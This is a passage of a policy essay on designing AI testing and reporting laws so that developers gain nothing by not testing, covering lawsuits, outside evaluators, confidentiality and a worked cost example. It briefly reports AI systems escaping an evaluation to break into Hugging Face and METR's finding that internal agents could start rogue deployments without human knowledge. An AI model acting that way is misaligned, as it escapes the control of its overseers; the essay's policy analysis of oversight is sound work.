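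These reasons apply much better to tests of a model's answers than to studies of its users. A developer needs to know how a chatbot replies to a lonely teenager in order to retrain it, but can retrain it without knowing whether that teenager is lonelier a year later.

Lawsuits are also much more likely over harm to users than over catastrophic risks. If nobody has yet used a model to help build a biological weapon, there are no past victims who could use a study of that risk as evidence. But chatbot users and their families are already suing over suicides and psychosis, and Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026) expects claimants to emphasise missing warnings and concealed data on risks. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) finds that AI lawsuits are beginning to focus on whether consumer applications are defective products. Because ChatGPT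 has had hundreds of millions of users, a study that found it harmed them could be very expensive for OpenAI.

If fear of lawsuits reduces AI developers' research on harms, long-term studies of users should decline first. OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face break-in is weak evidence against this, because it did not concern harm to ChatGPT's users. The October 2025 estimates are stronger evidence because they concern users who might sue, although they don't cover what happened to those users afterwards.

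### What data would show a chilling effect?

The most useful record would list every safety study that a developer's staff proposed, with its date, subject and outcome. Suppose a company used to start 20 studies of harm to users and 20 of catastrophic risk each quarter. If only the studies of harm to users fell to 10 after the Meta verdicts, fear of lawsuits would be a likely cause. If both fell to 10, a budget cut would be more likely. The record would also need to show which studies lawyers directed, since a company could run as many studies as before but keep more of them secret by having lawyers direct them.

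Developers probably have much of this information in their files, but it is unclear whether anyone outside collects it systematically. Outsiders can count the papers and safety documents that companies publish, but this leaves out rejected proposals and unpublished results. They could also check whether OpenAI keeps updating its estimates of distress among users, although the company has warned that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

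Official records will only partly show whether developers are studying harms less. The Federal Trade Commission's one-time orders could show how companies tested chatbots in 2025, but not how that testing changes over time. California will receive regular summaries, but they cover only catastrophic risk, and lawsuits are less likely to discourage that research than research on other harms.

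## How can a regulator obtain AI test results without rewarding ignorance?

A developer gains from ignorance if the law lets it skip a test, or if a bad result would hurt it more than having no result. Regulators can address both problems, but a rule that eases one may worsen the other. For example, a law that makes developers publish every result informs the public but also gives people who have already been injured more evidence for their lawsuits, so developers will want to run fewer tests.

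### Listing the tests

A regulator can require every large developer to run certain tests, so that skipping one is illegal regardless of what it would have found. Arnold and Llerena want minimum requirements for risk assessments so that companies can't avoid a duty to report by skimping on the assessment that triggers it. The requirements might include asking each new model 500 questions about dangerous viruses, trying the best known ways around its safeguards, and reporting the score. For harm to users, they might include a yearly survey of a random sample of teenagers, with a minimum sample size and the same questions each time.

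Any fixed list of test questions will age quickly, and a company that has seen the questions can train its model to refuse those and little else. Regulators can make this harder by keeping the questions secret and replacing them often, but they need the legal power to change the list without new legislation each time.

Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft federal bill that the Commerce Department would administer. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Anthropic has since said it will revise the wording on state laws.

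### Reporting by date

If a developer must report only when it finds a serious danger, it can avoid reporting by not looking, stopping a test early, or calling the result preliminary. Anthropic's draft bill would instead require outside evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about certain imminent risks within 72 hours of completing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A company couldn't escape that duty by not looking, but it could still benefit if delays kept an unfavorable assessment from being completed.

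A report due every three months removes most of these options, as long as it must list both the required tests the company ran and those it didn't. Arnold and Llerena write that METR favours periodic reports because they save time and because companies may rush an assessment that is due just before a release. A periodic report can also cover models that the company hasn't released. The METR post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a company's own use of a model can be dangerous, and that even a stored model could be stolen.

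METR has tried the periodic approach. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down. No accident or launch prompted the assessment, so a law that required assessments only at those times might never have produced this finding.

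A periodic report can be out of date soon after it appears. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so a yearly report would miss much of that change. A company might also put off risky work until just after the reporting date. Regulators can also require reports when certain activities occur, such as the start of training or the first internal use of a new model. For serious incidents, Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice at once and a full report later if an immediate one would interfere with the repair.

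### Letting outsiders run the tests

If someone other than the developer runs the tests, the developer can't avoid a bad result by choosing easy questions or not testing. The tester could be a public body, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or a private organisation.

Private testers need customers, however. Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, and evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The ban on tying payment to results wouldn't prevent this, because a developer could still rehire a lenient evaluator.

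An AI regulator could collect fees from developers and choose the testers itself. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a similar arrangement for factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. When factories chose and paid their auditors, the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. The economists then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

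The FRONTIER Act, a rival to Anthropic's draft, would require independent audits with rules that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Hashim prefers the act's treatment of evaluators to that in Anthropic's draft because the act would not let evaluators certify themselves. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports mandatory outside reviews.

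Testers also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require CAISI to test models before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement's effect would depend on whether CAISI had the staff and tools to test on time. The institute thinks a government service could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch, since there are only about five frontier developers to cover.

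METR's own assessment shows what a tester gives up when it has no legal right of access. Companies could withdraw from the exercise without any announcement and remove private information from the published report. METR says it accepted some redactions it might have fought because it needed good relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly supported nor very relevant. Guaranteed legal access would make such concessions less necessary.

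### Who sees the full results?

The regulator can receive everything while the public gets a summary. Some details have to be kept from the public, since a full report on biological weapons might include the exact prompts that made a model give dangerous instructions. Limiting publication may also protect the incentive to test. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, an AI-written summary, METR concedes that disclosure could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks, and suggests sending some information only to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

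Secrecy has serious drawbacks, though. Londoño argues that when officials keep results to themselves, everyone else must trust the government and the companies. People may suspect favouritism if a model passes and political revenge if it fails. And a parent deciding whether a child should use a chatbot can't take a bad score into account if the regulator keeps it secret.

A law can reduce these drawbacks by specifying what the summary must say. It could require the version of the model, the date and score of each test, the passing mark, and any required test that the developer didn't run. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* recommends that the public version discuss the biggest problems with a company's precautions rather than argue that the system is safe. The law could also set a date after which an uncorrected failure becomes public. Security researchers often give a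 software maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, which puts pressure on the maker without immediately helping attackers.

### Protecting the report but not the facts

Even a confidential report can end up in court if an injured person's lawyers demand it from the developer. Limited-use protection would let the regulator act on the report but bar its use in specified proceedings, such as lawsuits for damages.

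A 2022 US law requires companies to report cyberattacks against critical infrastructure but limits how those reports can be used against them. People suing a company can't obtain a report it wrote solely to comply with the law, though they can still seek its ordinary records through discovery. Regulators generally can't punish the company based on information they got only from that report.

An older US law protects surveys of dangerous roads. States needed the surveys to win federal money for repairs but feared that injured drivers would use them as evidence. In 2003 the US Supreme Court held that the law protected material an agency had collected for the repair programme, but not accident reports that a sheriff had made and kept for police work, even if the agency also had copies.

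For AI, such a rule could protect the developer's analysis and recommendations but leave the test data open to discovery. As with environmental audits, this protection may be too weak to change a company's behaviour. But protecting the data as well could deprive injured people of evidence that they can't reproduce.

A reasonable compromise would keep the data open and protect the developer's analysis, but withdraw that protection if the developer hides a result or fails to fix a serious problem by a set date. There is only weak evidence that state privilege laws increased environmental audits, so legal protection alone would probably not have a large effect.

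Londoño also asks whether a developer could still be liable if the government cleared its model based on a false safety claim. Lawmakers can answer this by stating that official clearance is no defence. They can protect a report and still hold the developer liable for the harm it describes.

Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine their reports and remove company names, so that regulators could learn about common problems without punishing whoever found them first. That should work better for an industry with hundreds of firms than for frontier AI, where readers could often guess which of a handful of developers wrote a report. It also wouldn't help a regulator that needed to stop one particular model.

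### Making missing tests costly

Courts could treat a developer's failure to run a standard test as evidence of carelessness. American judges already reason this way about other precautions. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although many tugs had none. It compared the small cost of a radio with the value of the cargo it could have saved. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards can carry legal weight for the same reason. If a published standard recommends a $50,000 test and the developer skips it, a jury may well find that unreasonable.

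If a developer skips a test, someone who is later injured may have no good evidence of what caused the injury. Wagner found this problem with toxic chemicals, and it remains even if the injured person can prove carelessness or the developer is strictly liable. A legislature could presume that the untested danger contributed to the injury unless the developer showed otherwise. Some developers would then pay for harm they hadn't caused, so it would be fairer to apply the presumption only when the skipped test was on a published list.

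Kierans and colleagues also propose limiting the liability of developers that obtain a safety certificate. They base the proposal on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the US nuclear industry must pay after an accident. A limit reduces the financial risk to a company of knowing about a danger. But someone else must bear any loss above the limit, and the limit does not by itself make an accident less likely.

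California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, gave businesses a financial reason to gather safety data without ordering them to run tests. Businesses with at least ten employees must warn people before knowingly exposing them to any chemical the state lists as known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. A business doesn't have to warn people if it can prove that the exposure is low enough. For cancer, the usual limit is one extra case among 100,000 people exposed throughout their lives. A business that breaks the rule can owe up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and private groups that sue can keep a quarter of the penalty.

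Under the old federal chemical law, missing data usually helped the manufacturer, because the government needed evidence before it could act. Under Proposition 65, however, a company selling a listed chemical can't show that an exposure is safe if nobody knows the safe level. This gave manufacturers a reason to want the state to set those levels, which it has now done for roughly 300 chemicals.

Proposition 65 has two weaknesses that an AI law would need to avoid. First, a warning is often cheaper than a study, and the state doesn't fine businesses for unnecessary warnings, so Californians see them nearly everywhere and easily ignore them. Second, the rule applies only to listed chemicals, which gives a company a reason not to run the first study that might get a chemical in its product listed.

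A direct copy of this rule for AI might require a chatbot company to tell users that it had never studied the product's effects on teenagers. Most users would probably click past the notice. It would be more effective to bar the company from offering the chatbot to teenagers until it could show results, which is closer to the rule for new medicines.

### Keeping records and protecting staff

A regulator can check whether a developer ran the required tests, but it can't easily find out which other tests managers rejected. The law could require developers to keep early drafts and to log every safety study that staff propose, along with who approved, changed or stopped it. In the Meta litigation, the plaintiffs could see what lawyers had changed in a set of slides only because the earlier versions still existed.

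Such a log would be useful evidence against the company, so managers might tell researchers to raise ideas aloud before writing them down. Lawmakers could respond by asking for only a few facts about each proposal and giving the log limited-use protection. They would still need employees to report proposals that were never logged.

Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who go to the authorities. If outside evaluators do much of the testing, employees also need protection when they speak to those evaluators, as OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed shows. A law could name approved evaluators, bind them to secrecy, and list what employees may tell them, so that companies and employees know the rules before a disagreement begins.

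### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, combined several of these designs in an outline for federal legislation on 30 November 2026. His essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

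- A developer would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or started using one internally. It would also disclose serious incidents, with sensitive details going to evaluators or regulators.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
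- A much stronger model might have to wait before helping to build its successors.
- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

These principles would remove several rewards for ignorance. A company's activities, rather than its findings, would trigger the duty to assess risks, and evaluators inside the company would have a good chance of noticing a skipped test. But the compulsory tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. They would not cover whether a chatbot makes teenagers lonelier, which is the kind of research that lawsuits are more likely to discourage.

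The power to block models would also give a developer a new reason to limit optional testing, since a bad result found by its own staff might cost it months of sales. Amodei's inside evaluators would therefore need to see informal experiments as well as the official tests.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He argued that testing has fixed costs that giant companies can absorb but the makers of many small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If a set of tests costs $5 million, that is 0.05% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, but 50% for a start-up with $10 million.

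Lawmakers can largely meet this objection by exempting small developers, as the state laws do for most of the duties they impose. However, VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. Lawmakers could address this by making the original developer test the basic model and asking companies that customise it to test only their changes. That would cost a start-up far less than repeating every test, though someone would have to decide which changes were big enough to require testing.

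Critics on the left also distrust the companies' role. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks President Trump is foolish to oppose regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Anthropic's draft bill gives that worry some support, because the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, which would not defer to the department or to the evaluators. In an essay published about six weeks after the draft leaked, Amodei asks for stricter rules, with licensed testers and an official power to block models.

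Weak testing rules pose a greater risk of rewarding ignorance than expensive ones do. A large developer can afford tests, but it gains most from a law that lets it choose its own tester and permanently fixes the list of tests. Anthropic's self-interest doesn't make its proposals wrong, but it gives lawmakers a reason to check who would license the testers, who would pay them, and who could change the tests.

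### One developer under three laws

Suppose a developer called Alder sells a companion chatbot that millions of teenagers use. Its researchers propose a $2 million study of whether heavy use makes teenagers more depressed, and they expect a 25% chance of finding clear harm. If they find it, Alder can spend $20 million on changes that save $80 million in future lawsuits and lost customers, for a net gain of $60 million. But if people the chatbot has already harmed learn of the finding, Alder will owe them an extra $120 million.

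Suppose that, without a reporting law, a bad finding has a 25% chance of becoming public through a leak or a lawsuit. The study is then worth 0.25 × (60 − 0.25 × 120) − 2, or $5.5 million, so Alder runs it.

Alder could also have its lawyers run the study for an extra $1 million. This would cut the chance of disclosure to 10%, but the engineers would learn less, so the changes would be worth only $40 million. The lawyer-run study would be worth 0.25 × (40 − 0.10 × 120) − 3, or $4 million. Alder therefore prefers the ordinary study.

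**Reporting only bad findings.** Suppose the law requires Alder to publish any finding of harm but doesn't require it to look for harm. The ordinary study is then worth 0.25 × (60 − 120) − 2, or minus $17 million. Alder will shield the research if its lawyers can argue that a privileged, preliminary result isn't a reportable finding. If the law closes that loophole, Alder will stop doing the research.

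**Fixed tests with public results.** If the study is compulsory and its results are public, Alder still expects to lose $17 million by running it, so it will break the law unless the expected penalty is larger. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not be enough. A larger penalty would make Alder comply, but Alder would weaken the study wherever the rules allowed. For example, a smaller survey with half the chance of detecting the harm would cut the expected loss to $9.5 million, even if it cost the same to run. Alder would also have no reason to add similar studies of its own.

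Publicity can also lead Alder to improve the research. If a clean result would bring in at least $23 million in extra profit, the study would pay for itself. Alder would then want outsiders to check the work, because the result would raise profits only if customers believed it.

**Fixed tests with confidential results and limited-use protection.** Here the report can't be used in a lawsuit, but the survey data remain open to discovery. If the chance that the harm becomes known stays at 25%, the study is again worth $5.5 million. Alder has no financial reason to resist the study and may run more if the protection covers them. If the chance rises above 30%, Alder will prefer to have lawyers run any optional studies.

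| Law | Value of an ordinary study to Alder | What Alder does | Average extra payment to past users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting law | $5.5 million | Runs the study | $7.5 million |
| Report only bad findings | −$17 million | Shields it, or stops if it can't | $3 million if shielded, nothing if stopped |
| Fixed tests, public results | −$17 million | Complies only if the penalty is large, and softens what it can | $30 million if it runs the full study |
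| Fixed tests, confidential results, limited use | $5.5 million | Runs the study and perhaps others | $7.5 million |

Past users do best when the results are public, provided the regulator can specify a good study and enforce the duty to run it. Confidentiality is more attractive if the regulator depends on Alder's own researchers to discover what to study, but it stops working if the regulator's response costs Alder too much. Suppose officials react to a bad result by suspending sales, which costs Alder another $30 million. The study is then worth minus $2 million to Alder, and the company will again look for the weakest version the rules permit.

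The choice is easier before a product goes on sale, because there are no past users to compensate. The same study would then be worth $13 million to Alder even if the law made the results public. Regulators can therefore ask companies to publish much more about tests done before release, and keep limited-use protection for studies of products that people already use.

### What the rules cannot settle

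Regulators may not know which tests matter. While OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills, the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, behavior the evaluation had not set out to test. A developer can also pass every required test while avoiding the questions that worry its staff. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge alongside formal compliance procedures in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

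Required tests can also take people away from open-ended research. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced". They are struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments request while also developing the science needed to judge the risks. If a developer has 20 safety testers and newly required tests occupy 18 of them, only two can look for dangers that nobody has listed.

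A regulator could reserve some of the required testing time, say a fifth, for experiments that the testers choose themselves. It could check the hours spent and ask for a short account of what the testers tried. A company could still fill those hours with easy experiments, but that would be harder if outside evaluators chose some of the experiments.

US free-speech law limits what a regulator can make companies say. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government has considerable freedom to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. Courts are much more skeptical of rules that make a company express an opinion. In 2023, a federal appeals court barred California from requiring a Proposition 65 cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists and regulators disagreed about whether it causes cancer.

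Keeping a report confidential doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In 2024 the same appeals court blocked a California requirement that online companies report to the state on how their services might expose children to harmful content. The reports wouldn't have been public, but the court thought the requirement would still probably violate the right to free speech by making companies state opinions on a disputed subject.

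A rule that requires developers to report the results of a defined test is easier to defend than one that requires them to say whether their product is dangerous. For example, a developer can report that its chatbot encouraged self-harm in 12 of 500 test conversations. The regulator or an outside evaluator can then judge what that number means and publish the judgement under its own name.
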